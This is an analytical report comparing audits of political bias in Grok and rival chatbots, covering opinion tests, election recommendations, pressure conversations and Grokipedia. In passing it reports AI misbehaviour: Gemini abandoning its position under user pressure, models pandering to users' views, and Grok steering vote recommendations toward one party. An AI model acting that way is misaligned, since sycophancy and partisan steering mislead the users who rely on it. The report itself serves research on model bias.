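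On 13 November 2025, Anthropic published a comparison of six models that used a different idea of neutrality, as Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported. Its testers sent the models pairs of requests from opposite political sides instead of asking for their views. In one pair, quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic*, they requested an argument that the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and then an argument that it weakens it. The test had 1,350 pairs, according to *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness*.

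A grading model compared the two replies for detail and engagement, and checked whether they acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model had refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed on 97% of the pairs and Grok 4 on 96%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 (95%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%). GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%.

Anthropic had no incentive to favor a competitor, and it used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, so Grok's second place is fairly credible. Llama's low score depends more on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts, its grades differed from Claude's most for Llama. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of replies as even when one only called the issue complex, while Claude marked such pairs as uneven.

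A score of 96% means Grok 4 put about equal effort into helping either side when asked. The score doesn't show which side Grok takes when nobody assigns it one. A model that commits fully to any position a user requests would score well, and the same trait could produce the extreme answers that Promptfoo recorded.

The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* interpreted the project as an attempt to align Claude with US political demands. But eWeek reported that Anthropic had been working on it since early 2024, more than a year before the order. The order may explain why Anthropic published when it did.

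### The claim for Grok 4.20

xAI made its own comparison in early 2026, when it released a beta of Grok 4.20. "Grok 4.20 is the only non-woke AI in existence", a spokesperson told Fox News, as quoted by Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. The spokesperson added that "the woke mind virus" had lobotomised every other major model.

The evidence was screenshots that Musk and others had posted on X. Asked whether America is on stolen land, Grok said "No", ChatGPT and Claude said yes, and Gemini called the answer complex. Asked to answer yes or no on whether Trump is racist, Grok said "No" and the other three declined to choose. Asked whether Trump was right to authorise the recent strike on Iran, Grok said "yes", ChatGPT said "no", and the other two said the question was too nuanced.

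Grok's admirers chose which questions to share, so the answers don't show how it responds in general. They do show that Grok was willing to give a verdict, which was one of Musk's original aims. Each verdict also suited the Trump administration. Under most of the audits' rules, the chatbots that explained why people disagree would count as more neutral than the one that picked a side, whichever side it was. The spokesperson's statement cites no measurement.

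In reply, OpenAI told Fox News that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any detectable political bias. OpenAI had published its own test in October 2025, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics and five measures of bias. The 0.01% figure covers real traffic, and most people use ChatGPT for things other than politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

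### News questions before the midterms

Forum AI published a much larger audit in May 2026. Campbell Brown, a former head of news partnerships at Meta, co-founded the startup in 2025. The company put 3,136 prompts about news to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and collected 12,542 responses. According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, a bipartisan group that included former Cabinet officials, economists and journalists defined what a good answer looks like. The company then adjusted a set of AI judges until they agreed with the experts 86% of the time.

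Almost a quarter of all responses failed the neutrality check. ChatGPT's failures leaned left 16 times as often as right, Claude's 13 times and Gemini's five times, while Grok's failures leaned right four times as often as left. On prompts about elections, 76% of Grok's failures leaned right, and at least 90% of each rival's failures leaned left.

These ratios cover only the answers that failed. If Grok failed about as often as the average, roughly 19 of every 100 answers leaned right, five leaned left, and the other three-quarters passed. That is a clear tilt, but a user who asked only a few questions might not notice it.

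In an example from Forum AI, one prompt stated that voter ID laws protect democracy and another that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with both. Grok consistently took the conservative position and failed both checks. Claude and Gemini passed because they engaged with each claim without endorsing it. In another answer, Grok attributed most of the shortage of women in technology to "differences in occupational interests and cognitive profiles between the sexes".

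The audit is also one of the few relevant to Musk's claim that Grok seeks the truth. The judges found at least one factual error in 43% of Grok's answers, compared with 41% for Claude, 25% for Gemini and 9% for ChatGPT. On elections Grok's rate was nearly 52%, the highest of the four, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. Many of these errors were small, such as a wrong date, but a model that is more truth-seeking than its rivals should not make more of them.

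Forum AI has a commercial interest in showing that AI companies need outside evaluators. Anthropic asked to see the underlying data, and the other three companies did not comment.

### The Washington Post's thirty-word answers

A month later, Washington Post reporter Kevin Schaul tested Grok 4.3 and five other models for *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). He used the questions that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had written for their study of American readers. He sent them through the APIs with a short system prompt that limited each answer to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. He read each answer and recorded whether it included a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

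One question was about *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that loosened limits on corporate spending in elections. Four invented answers show how the coding works:

| Answer | Code |
|---|---|
| "The ruling should be overturned. It lets wealthy donors spend without limit and drowns out ordinary voters." | left only |
| "The ruling should stand. Political spending is a form of speech, and government shouldn't decide who may speak." | right only |
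| "Critics say the ruling gives wealthy donors too much power. Supporters say it protects free speech." | both |
| "Overturn it. Supporters say it protects free speech, but unlimited spending gives wealthy donors far too much influence." | both |

In the actual test, OpenAI's model gave an answer like the first, while Google's and Anthropic's models each presented opposing perspectives. The fourth answer takes the same side as the first but includes a conservative argument, so a coder who follows the rule strictly would count it as "both". A high share of "both" answers therefore shows that a model mentions each side, but not necessarily that it treats them equally.

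Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* reprinted the percentages, and The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* named the versions:

| Model | Left only | Right only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
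| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Grok gave far more right-only answers than any other model, but it gave even more left-only answers. Schaul reported this as a sign that even Grok leans left on average. The percentages fit 30 questions, the number in the original study, so Grok gave about 12 left-only answers, 10 right-only and 8 with both. If a fair coin were tossed 22 times, the results would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 10 more than 80% of the time. A slightly different list of questions could have reversed the order, so the test doesn't establish that Grok 4.3 leaned left.

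Mediaite called Grok and Gemini "by far the most balanced". Gemini usually gave both sides of a question, while Grok usually gave only one, which was the left's about as often as the right's. Someone who asked Grok only about trans rights would have got a right-wing answer with no counterargument.

The Decoder noted that Grok's position on trans rights matched Musk's and took this as a sign of deliberate intervention on certain topics. That is plausible, but many conservatives hold the same position, so training on conservative text could also have produced it.

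On the same questions, American readers had placed Grok furthest left in the round that covered models released by late summer 2025. Less than a year later, Grok 4.3 gave the most right-only answers in the Post's test. Part of the contrast may come from the method, since the answers Schaul collected were shorter and he coded the arguments himself instead of asking readers what slant they perceived. But the other companies' models were tested with the same two methods and didn't move in the same way, and OpenAI's remained clearly on the left, so Grok's weights had probably changed.

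### Arya, a chatbot built to be conservative

The social network Gab says it built its Arya model "with Christian values and conservative principles". Arya is a useful comparison with Grok because Gab did not have to balance conservatism against a promise of neutrality.

On questionnaires, Arya looks like a successful attempt to build a conservative chatbot. In the Brookings test, it was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both axes of the Political Compass, and Pew's quiz placed it in the "faith and flag conservative" group, the one furthest to the right. It rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20, while nearly every other chatbot rated both 50 or declined to answer.

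In the Post's test, Arya gave left-only answers half the time. Schaul put the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning arguments at 12 to 1, though the percentages imply about 15 to 1. The difference may come from the repeat runs he used to check consistency. Grok, whose maker claims to want neutrality, gave about ten times as many right-only answers as Arya, which was designed to be conservative.

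Gab may have changed Arya in the months between the two tests. The setups also differed, since Brookings used the paid chat product, with whatever instructions Gab gives it, while Schaul used an API with his own system prompt. If much of Arya's conservatism came from Gab's instructions, Schaul's test could have missed it.

Brookings also found that Arya did not give the same answer all three times on 42.5% of the questions, and that it garbled the answer options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". This looks like fine-tuning that taught the model to pick conservative options on a questionnaire and did little else. The training experiments suggest that this is the easy part of changing a model's values.

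Truth Search, the chatbot on Truth Social, runs on technology from the search company Perplexity and changes only which sources it retrieves. Brookings found that it cited a handful of mostly conservative outlets for every question. Its answers still placed it on the left in both quizzes, and Pew's classed it as "outsider left". The sources were often barely relevant to the question, which may be why they had so little influence on its answers.

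### Thirteen rounds of argument

The test that ranked Grok most neutral was the only one of these tests to measure whether a model stays neutral when a user keeps pushing. Vetto, a company that designs evaluations, created 54 characters with political opinions, spread evenly over a grid from left to right on economics and from progressive to traditional on social questions. Another model played each character in a conversation of 26 to 30 messages and increased the pressure as it went on. Vetto ran each conversation three times per model through the API, without a system prompt.

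Four AI judges scored the transcripts on up to 11 criteria, such as whether the model declined to take sides and whether it ended with the same position it started with. A model passed if a majority of the judges agreed that it had. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, Claude Fable 5 55%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%.

In one conversation, a fictional nurse pressed Gemini to say that the economy had been better under Biden than under Trump. Gemini first replied that both sides could point to different figures. Ten messages later, with no new evidence, it told her "You are absolutely right" and called the statistics meaningless beside the suffering she had described. Grok held its position in 61% of such tests and Gemini in 4%.

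Grok scored highest on declining to endorse a side, at 59%, compared with 20% for the better of the two Claude models. Musk had advertised the opposite in late February, when he praised Grok 4.20 for not equivocating. But Grok was also the model that failed every time a user demanded a choice between two Brazilian presidential candidates.

Grok stayed neutral 80% of the time with characters on the economic left and 66% of the time with those on the right, so it gave way more often to people with conservative views. Vetto considered this consistent with a conservative lean on economics but warned that each group contained only 18 scenarios.

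### Why the audits disagree

Most of the contradictions disappear once the results stand beside what each tester counted as neutral:

| Audit | Grok tested | What counted as neutral | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Grok 4, API | the midpoint of a left-right scale | left of centre |
| Brookings | paid chat version, autumn 2025 | the middle of two quizzes | moved right on one, left-leaning on the other |
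| Anthropic | Grok 4 | equal effort for either side on request | 96%, second of six |
| Forum AI | chatbot, spring 2026 | no clear lean in the eyes of trained judges | failures 4 to 1 to the right |
| Schaul | Grok 4.3, API | both sides in one short answer | 40% left only, 33% right only |
| Vetto | Grok 4.3, API | staying out of the argument under pressure | 72%, first of five |

In Forum AI's test the chatbots cited web pages, so Grok's answers reflected its search results as well as its training. Grok cited commercial sources in 74% of its responses, more than any other chatbot, and used an ammunition retailer's blog to answer a question about liberals' views on gun regulation. Some of its rightward tilt could have come from such pages. The Post and Vetto tested Grok without the instructions xAI gives it in its consumer products, so the right-leaning answers they recorded almost certainly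 came from the model's weights. In the summer of 2025, by contrast, most of what set Grok apart was in the prompt.

A thirty-word answer has room for a verdict and one reason, or for one sentence on each side, so a model that would normally set out both cases may drop one. Anthropic made this objection to the Post, saying that Claude usually has more room for context. The format can matter a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most balanced model in the Post's single answers and the least neutral in Vetto's long conversations.

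AI judges can disagree widely about whether a text is neutral. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four models rate the same encyclopedia articles about politicians. DeepSeek called 86.9% of them neutral, while Claude called only 25% neutral. Rankings are more consistent. In Vetto's test, Grok's pass rate ranged from 62% with the strictest judge to 80% with the most generous, but all four judges put the five models in the same order. Small gaps and absolute percentages are therefore less reliable than a large difference between two models rated by the same judges.

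The questions testers choose partly determine what counts as the political centre. One of the Post's questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour. Few conservatives hold that view, so a model that rejects it is hardly showing left-wing bias. But one question in 30 changes a score by only about three points, which can't account for OpenAI's 80%. The Decoder also objected that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus, so balanced answers to those questions would be less accurate.

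*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 political role-play scenarios. Three AI judges scored them from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal), so the results depend on where those judges place the centre. Seven models averaged between +25 and +39, and Grok averaged −8. Grok's answers varied so much between scenarios that its slightly conservative average could be chance, in which case it was the only model near the centre.

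But the researchers had also tested their judges on sample answers, and the judges scored a deliberately balanced one at +15.5. If that is the real centre, Grok was about 23 points to the right, more than three times the standard error, and Llama was equally far to the left. Claude would then be the closest to neutral, at 9 points to the left. This 15-point shift on a 200-point scale changes Grok from the most centrist model in the group to one of the two furthest from the centre, though the corrected figures are rough because the calibration rests on very few sample answers.

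## Recommending candidates and taking positions in elections

By mid-2026, audits that used opinion questions had placed Grok anywhere from slightly left of centre to clearly on the right. None of these audits asked Grok whom to vote for. Its answer to that question was far more one-sided than its opinions.

On 21 October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections of 3 November, Convovo, a research and design studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races for Congress and state governorships. It asked about each race three times, using the companies' APIs with web search on. The prompt named the race but not the candidates or their parties, and it included the instruction: "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, examined the code and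 data that Convovo published.

Grok picked Republicans 92% of the time and GPT picked Democrats 97% of the time. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* applies the first figure to all races, but both percentages cover only the answers that chose a candidate from one of the two main parties. Counting every answer gives a less extreme picture:

| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
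|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 (66%) | 29 (2%) |
| Democrat | 86 (6%) | 1,082 (75%) |
| Other | 24 (2%) | 13 (1%) |
| Refusal | 375 (26%) | 313 (22%) |

Grok's picks still tilted heavily toward Republicans. Most House districts are safe for one party, so a model that recommended the likely winner would have split its picks roughly evenly between the parties. According to IBTimes UK, Grok was more likely to recommend the Democrat when the Republican faced a serious controversy, such as accusations of Nazi sympathies.

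The 92% figure is hard to reconcile with the Washington Post's test a few months earlier, in which Grok 4.3 gave slightly more left-only answers than right-only ones. The newer version may have moved further right, but a forced choice between two parties can also turn a small lean into a lopsided result. In an invented example, a model rates each race from −10 to +10, with positive numbers favouring the Republican, and always picks the favoured candidate. If its ratings average +1, it picks the Republican in 92% of races when their standard deviation is 0.7, but in only 58% when it is 5.

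Candidates from the same party tend to hold similar positions, so Grok was answering almost the same question 479 times. The 92% therefore shows that its lean was consistent, but is little evidence of how strong it was. The same applies to GPT.

Both companies' consumer apps declined to answer the question, though Parikh said simple prompts could get around the refusals and produced largely similar recommendations. OpenAI objected that an API test doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. This objection matters for estimating how many voters got such advice, but less for studying what xAI trained into Grok.

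### Weights, sources or instructions

At the request of the news site TechCrunch, Parikh repeated 30 of the races with search off and the candidates' names in the prompt. Grok declined to choose in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three. GPT picked 24 Democrats and one Republican, and declined five times. In a run of all 479 races with names and no search, Grok refused all three times in 441 races, while GPT did so in 43, according to 林.

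Parikh concluded that GPT's choice was mostly already set "in the weights". He said that for Grok "it really is the search pattern" that determines the result, meaning the search terms and sources.

His conclusion about GPT is well supported, because GPT made the same choices with nothing to read. His conclusion about Grok is weaker, because a refusal hides any preference the model may have, and three Democratic picks are too few to reveal one. Frequent refusal also seems to be fairly new for Grok. *LLMs as voting advice machines* gave models simulated American voters to advise, and Grok 4.1 Fast refused only 6.7% of the time, the lowest rate of any model. Gemini 3 Flash refused 91.7% of the time. *Which party has your vote?*, on the software company Opper's website, records one answer from each of five models, and only Grok 4.1 Fast chose the Republicans. One answer proves very little, but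 it is a reason not to treat Grok 4.7's refusals as neutrality, since xAI may have trained the model to decline such questions without changing what it would choose.

The test also removed search and added the candidates' names at the same time. Convovo also ran the original wording without search, but a model with no information about who is standing can hardly recommend anyone.

A bigger problem is that Grok's weights partly determine what it searches for. Grok writes its own search terms, and it looked up candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy more often than GPT, which searched more for healthcare and abortion. Voters who care most about immigration tend to prefer Republicans, and those who care most about abortion rights tend to prefer Democrats. A model could therefore recommend opposing candidates from accurate pages, depending on which subjects it looked up.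 The subjects it chooses when nobody has told it what matters reflect its priorities, which are part of its default values.

On the other hand, Grok searched for both candidates more consistently. GPT more often looked up the Democrat and sometimes overlooked the Republican opponent.

Grok's sources leaned conservative, as its picks did. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of its answers, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%, and X in 41%. It also used nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Grok may have tended to choose conservative pages, or xAI's search tool may have ranked them highly. Advocacy groups also write many of the pages that a search for "who should I vote for" returns, which may explain why Grok cited voter guides, but not why it cited conservative ones so much more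 than progressive ones.

Grok doesn't usually rely on these sources for elections. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models an open question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days before the midterms. Grok searched for the candidates, the issues and how to vote. The news outlet it used most was the New York Times, although xAI's instructions had at times told it to distrust the media. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since a voter guide isn't a news outlet and Miyazaki and Thompson didn't press the models to choose a candidate. Together, the two findings suggest that Grok uses the conservative guides mainly when a user insists that it name a candidate.

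Instructions are the hardest cause to assess. 林 reported that Convovo added no system prompt, yet each request to Grok contained about 1,240 input tokens (roughly 900 English words) that the researchers hadn't written and could neither read nor remove. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) described these tokens as possible hidden instructions. In February 2025, Grok's prompt did contain an undisclosed line protecting Musk and Trump. But a description of the search tool and how to use it could easily take up 1,240 tokens without mentioning politics.

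Comparing the token count with search on and off would help show where the extra text comes from. If the text disappears when search is off, it probably belongs to the search tool. If it remains, earlier API tests meant to study Grok without instructions may have included some.

Convovo could test whether the sources determine each model's picks by swapping them. It recorded what each model cited, so it could give Grok the pages GPT found and GPT the pages Grok found, with search switched off for both. If Grok then picked Democrats, the pages would be deciding the result. If it still picked Republicans, the cause would be the weights or the unseen text. Until someone runs this test, the most plausible account is that Grok's training influences which subjects it looks up, and the pages it finds then provide the arguments for choosing a Republican.

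### The straight Democratic tickets of November 2025

A year before the midterms, conservatives complained that Grok told people to vote for Democrats. On 4 November 2025, when several states held elections, an X account called Insider Wire posted a screenshot in which Grok filled in a sample Virginia ballot with Democrats only. Libs of TikTok, a large conservative account, posted a similar result and asked Musk to explain it.

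*Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025), an article on the conservative site PJ Media, describes an attempt to reproduce Grok's voting recommendations. Grok did not recommend a specific candidate in Virginia or New York. When given an image of California's Proposition 50, a measure to redraw the state's congressional districts, it recommended voting yes, arguing that the new map would offset one drawn in Texas. It called this a pragmatic step towards fairer maps. PJ Media called the answers "election interference".

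This evidence is very weak. Nobody counted how often Grok gave such answers, and people who got a balanced reply had little reason to post it. The one writer who described asking Grok about the candidate races did not get the result in the headline, and the recommendation on Proposition 50 is a single answer.

Grok may have switched parties within a year, but these reports aren't directly comparable with Convovo's results. In 2025, users showed the public product a picture of a ballot, while Convovo sent the API the name of a race. The versions of Grok also differed. The users' screenshots therefore can't establish which party Grok favored at first.

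### Party advice in Japan

Convovo's prompt did not describe the voter. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) tested how models respond when the voter has opinions. Andrew Hall also worked on the Stanford study of how American readers perceive chatbots' slant.

During Japan's snap election in early 2026, he and Sho Miyazaki created 36,300 profiles of imaginary voters and asked models which of the 11 parties on the party ballot each voter should support. The profiles varied by gender, region and type of area. Most also included a left-wing or right-wing position on one of 12 issues, such as defence spending or nuclear power, while profiles in a control group had none. The researchers tested Grok 4.1 Fast twice, once with ordinary web search and once with X search added.

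When the profile contained no policy position, Grok recommended the Liberal Democratic Party 50% of the time with web search and 41% with X added. The party is conservative and has governed Japan for most of the post-war period. Grok almost never chose the Communist Party. OpenAI's older GPT-4o Mini recommended the Liberal Democrats about as often, at 48%, so the tendency wasn't unique to Grok. A model given little information about a voter may name the most prominent party. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused more than half of these requests.

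When the voter opposed amending Japan's constitution, the probability that Grok with X search would recommend the Communists rose from zero to 98%. All the models shifted in the same direction, but this was the largest effect. At least two other left-wing parties held the same position, so matching voters to parties by policy doesn't explain why the Communists got nearly all the recommendations.

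Miyazaki and Hall traced the pattern to which sources the models could access. The Communist Party's website and newspaper are free and open to the crawlers AI companies use to collect web pages, while Japan's major news outlets block them. The models also often treated the party newspaper as independent journalism. This explains why models from three companies converged on one party, but it explains the size of Grok's effect less well. Grok's swing was larger than GPT-5 Mini's, even though Grok without X search relied mainly on national newspapers in 48% of its answers, while GPT-5 Mini relied mainly on party websites in 42%.

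Adding X as a source changed Grok's recommendations little. Grok recommended the Liberal Democrats 1.4 points less often, the Communists 1.0 points less often, and the left-wing party Reiwa 1.9 points more often. Reading X therefore doesn't automatically move its recommendations to the right, though posts about Japanese politics come from a different mix of people. In its answers about American races, Grok cited X 41% of the time.

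In March 2026 Miyazaki and Hall repeated the test on newer models and found the same pattern. One of the models was Grok 4.20, which xAI had just advertised as the only "non-woke" AI. It also became much more likely to recommend the Communists to left-leaning voters.

Grok also adapts to users who never state their politics. *AI Pandering*, an audit in which language models played users with different ideologies, reports that ChatGPT and Grok converged on the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. In Vetto's test, by contrast, Grok 4.3 stayed neutral more often than its rivals. Both tests used long conversations, but they covered different topics and scored different things. Whichever test is closer to ordinary use, a voter who talks to Grok about politics first may get different advice from someone who only names a race.

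### Sweden's election and 107 propositions

People also use chatbots to write about politics. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues studied this in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), before Sweden's parliamentary election of 13 September 2026. Co-author Paul Röttger had criticised forced-choice questionnaires in his spinning-arrow paper.

The researchers collected 107 propositions, mostly from online quizzes that match Swedish voters to parties. They combined each one with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech, a policy brief or a social media caption. Each task had a neutral version, a version asking the model to argue for the proposition, and a version asking it to argue against the proposition. They sent the resulting 24,717 prompts to each of six models, including Grok 4.3, through an API between 30 July and 12 August.

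To find the models' positions, Bruinsma and colleagues used the neutral prompts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each text from +2, if it argued only for the proposition, to −2, if it argued only against, with 0 for a balanced text. One proposition was that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. Grok wrote 11 texts entirely in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against. It also refused three times, and refusals don't count. Its position was therefore:

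(2×11 + 1×1 + 0×25 − 1×17 − 2×20) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. The gap was widest on whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, where Grok scored +1.22 and the others averaged −0.03.

The researchers then calculated how closely each pair of models agreed on which propositions to support more and which less. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models' scores rise and fall together perfectly. Grok's average correlation with the other five was 0.63, while the others averaged between 0.77 and 0.82. ChatGPT's scores were further from the rest in absolute terms, but mainly because it wrote balanced texts where the others took a side.

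Models tend to argue for whatever proposition they are given. At least half of Grok's texts argued only in favour on 50 of the 107 propositions, more than for any other model, and there was no proposition that a majority of its texts argued against. Grok's support for reporting migrants may therefore partly reflect this tendency. The result on legal gender is better evidence of a conservative position, because Grok leaned against the proposition while the other models supported it. Consistent with this, Grok also supported repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act much more strongly than they did.

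Bruinsma and colleagues set aside 540 texts for two people to code independently as a check on the scoring, but had not finished that work when they published. Small errors in the model's scoring of Swedish political writing could shift many scores, but they would create these gaps only if they were different for Grok than for the others.

All six models, including Grok, were nearest to the centre-left Social Democrats, by average distance over the 97 propositions with known party positions. Grok was practically as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party, with an average distance of 1.49 from each. Of the six models, Grok was the furthest from the Left Party and the closest to the nationalist Sweden Democrats.

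These distances are a crude measure. The researchers coded each party at ±1 or ±2 on every proposition, so even a model that wrote only balanced texts would be 1 to 2 points from every party. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant differences between parties for any model. Grok's overall party preference wasn't distinctive, though its positions on gender and migration were.

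### How far the defaults had changed

Of the three studies, the Swedish one comes closest to measuring default values. Its neutral prompts did not state the user's opinion or demand a verdict, and the other models wrote on the same propositions. Each request contained a single writing task, so the differences probably come from Grok's weights, unless xAI's API adds political instructions that nobody outside can see. But the study compares Grok with its rivals at only one time, so it cannot show by itself that Grok changed. That conclusion also depends on evidence that Grok resembled those rivals in the summer of 2025 when run without a system prompt. That evidence came from American questions, and nobody appears to have asked the older versions about Swedish deportation rules.

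Convovo's 92% is more dramatic but is weaker evidence that Grok's values changed. The Republican picks came when Grok could search the web. Without web access, it mostly refused to choose, even though the prompt demanded a name, and its app refused too. The change may be in which issues Grok looks up, which is narrower than loyalty to a party. Either way, a voting tool built on Grok 4.7 with search would give its users mostly Republican recommendations.

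The Japanese results also count against the idea that xAI had trained Grok to steer voters to the right whatever they believe. A model trained to do that would not recommend the Communists to nearly every opponent of constitutional amendment. However, those tests used earlier versions, and Grok 4.7 may behave differently. Testing it with the same Japanese profiles, or with American ones that state an opinion, would show whether its recommendations still follow the voter's views.

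## Grokipedia compared with Wikipedia

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes, shows what the model produces when xAI chooses the task. In the election studies, researchers and voters chose the questions.

xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. Readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides whether to make them. Musk had called Wikipedia, which volunteers write, an "extension of legacy media propaganda", and he promised that Grokipedia would offer "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth", as Triedman and Mantzarlis noted in *What did Elon change?* (2025). The project resembles a small version of his plan to have Grok rewrite the text that later models train on.

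Musk's promise can be tested. If Wikipedia has a left-wing bias and Grokipedia corrects it, Grokipedia's articles on politicians should be closer to neutral than Wikipedia's.

### Copied articles and rewritten ones

Much of Grokipedia's first version came from Wikipedia. Triedman and Mantzarlis collected nearly all of its articles within days of the launch and found that 56% carried a notice saying Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. Some articles without the notice also copied parts of Wikipedia. One on an Indian power station reproduced Wikipedia's opening sentences, including a typing error.

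Grok had rewritten articles on contested subjects much more often than other articles. Of 2,056 articles on subjects that Wikipedia's editors class as controversial, 93% lacked the notice, compared with 44% of all articles. Wikipedia's page on media bias in the United States begins with the history of American newspapers, while Grokipedia's begins by defining the subject as an "empirically observed left-liberal slant" in the major outlets.

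The rewriting also changed the sources. Among the articles without a notice, 11.7% cited at least one site that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.9% of the same articles on Wikipedia. The blacklist is a questionable measure, because Musk built Grokipedia partly to escape Wikipedia's judgments about sources, but an independent set of reliability ratings gave a similar result. Grokipedia also had 42 citations to Stormfront, a neo-Nazi forum. Such citations were a tiny share of the total.

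*Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 17,790 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles with Grokipedia's versions from November 2025. About a third were near copies. In the rest, the news outlets Grokipedia cited were further right on average than Wikipedia's, though most still leaned left.

Two smaller studies looked at the articles' political content. Eibl and colleagues compared six pairs of articles and found that Grokipedia leaned modestly to the right of Wikipedia. Hadad and colleagues compared 395 pairs and found that Grokipedia's introductions to articles on US politics were more flattering. These early studies all examined the first version of Grokipedia, which had much longer articles. Among the articles about politicians that Vlahos and colleagues later checked, the average length fell from about 15,500 words to 6,500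 in version 0.2, so the early findings may not fully apply to the newer text.

### Four judges and 1,394 politicians

Vlahos and colleagues ran the largest test of whether Grokipedia's articles on politicians are neutral. They listed people who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023 and kept the 1,394 with usable articles in both Grokipedia and Wikipedia. They collected the articles on 26 March 2026.

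To place these politicians politically, they used V-Party, a dataset in which experts score parties on their positions. They chose nine dimensions, including economic policy, immigration, LGBT equality and populism. Because experts did the scoring, no language model decided who counted as right-wing. The drawback is that each politician gets their party's score, even if they disagree with the party.

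The four AI judges, including Grok 4, then rated each article once on a scale from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour), with 0 for neutral.

| Judge | Grokipedia articles rated biased | Wikipedia articles rated biased |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 65.3% |
| Grok 4 | 34.4% | 30.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 20.8% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.9% | 10.3% |
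| **Average** | **39.0%** | **29.7%** |

All four judges found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, but Claude's ratings account for much of the difference between the averages. Without them, the averages would be 23.7% for Grokipedia and 17.9% for Wikipedia.

These percentages don't show which politicians benefit from the bias. To find out, Vlahos and colleagues took each judge's rating of a politician's Wikipedia article and subtracted its rating of the Grokipedia one. A negative difference means that Grokipedia's article is the more favourable. They then fitted a regression, which estimates how the difference changes with the party's positions:

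difference = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₉x₉ + error

Each x is the party's score on one dimension, measured in standard deviations from the sample average. Each β is how much the difference changes when that score rises by one standard deviation and the other eight stay the same. The constant α is the expected difference for a politician whose party is average on all nine dimensions.

The estimated α was −0.165, so Grokipedia's articles were slightly more favourable to the average politician than Wikipedia's. The β for right-wing economic policy was −0.226, so the expected difference for a party one standard deviation further right is −0.165 − 0.226 = −0.391, or about two-fifths of a step on the rating scale. The β for LGBT equality was +0.172, which almost cancels α, so politicians from parties that support LGBT equality more strongly than average got about equally favourable articles from both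 encyclopedias.

In separate regressions for each encyclopedia, a party's economic position made almost no difference to its rating on Wikipedia (−0.005 per standard deviation), while a position further right raised the rating by 0.221 on Grokipedia. Support for LGBT equality raised the rating by 0.077 on Wikipedia and lowered it by 0.095 on Grokipedia.

Musk's complaint about Wikipedia therefore has some support on social questions, but Grokipedia tilts about as far the other way. It also tilts on economics, where the judges hadn't found a tilt in Wikipedia. The tilt doesn't extend to everything associated with the populist right, because Grokipedia was also more favorable to politicians from parties committed to democratic norms.

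The effects are modest. The regressions explain 22% of the variation in ratings for Grokipedia and 6% for Wikipedia, but these figures include differences in how strict the judges were. A rough calculation from the published numbers suggests that party positions alone explain about 15% for Grokipedia and less than 2% for Wikipedia.

### Grok as author and as judge

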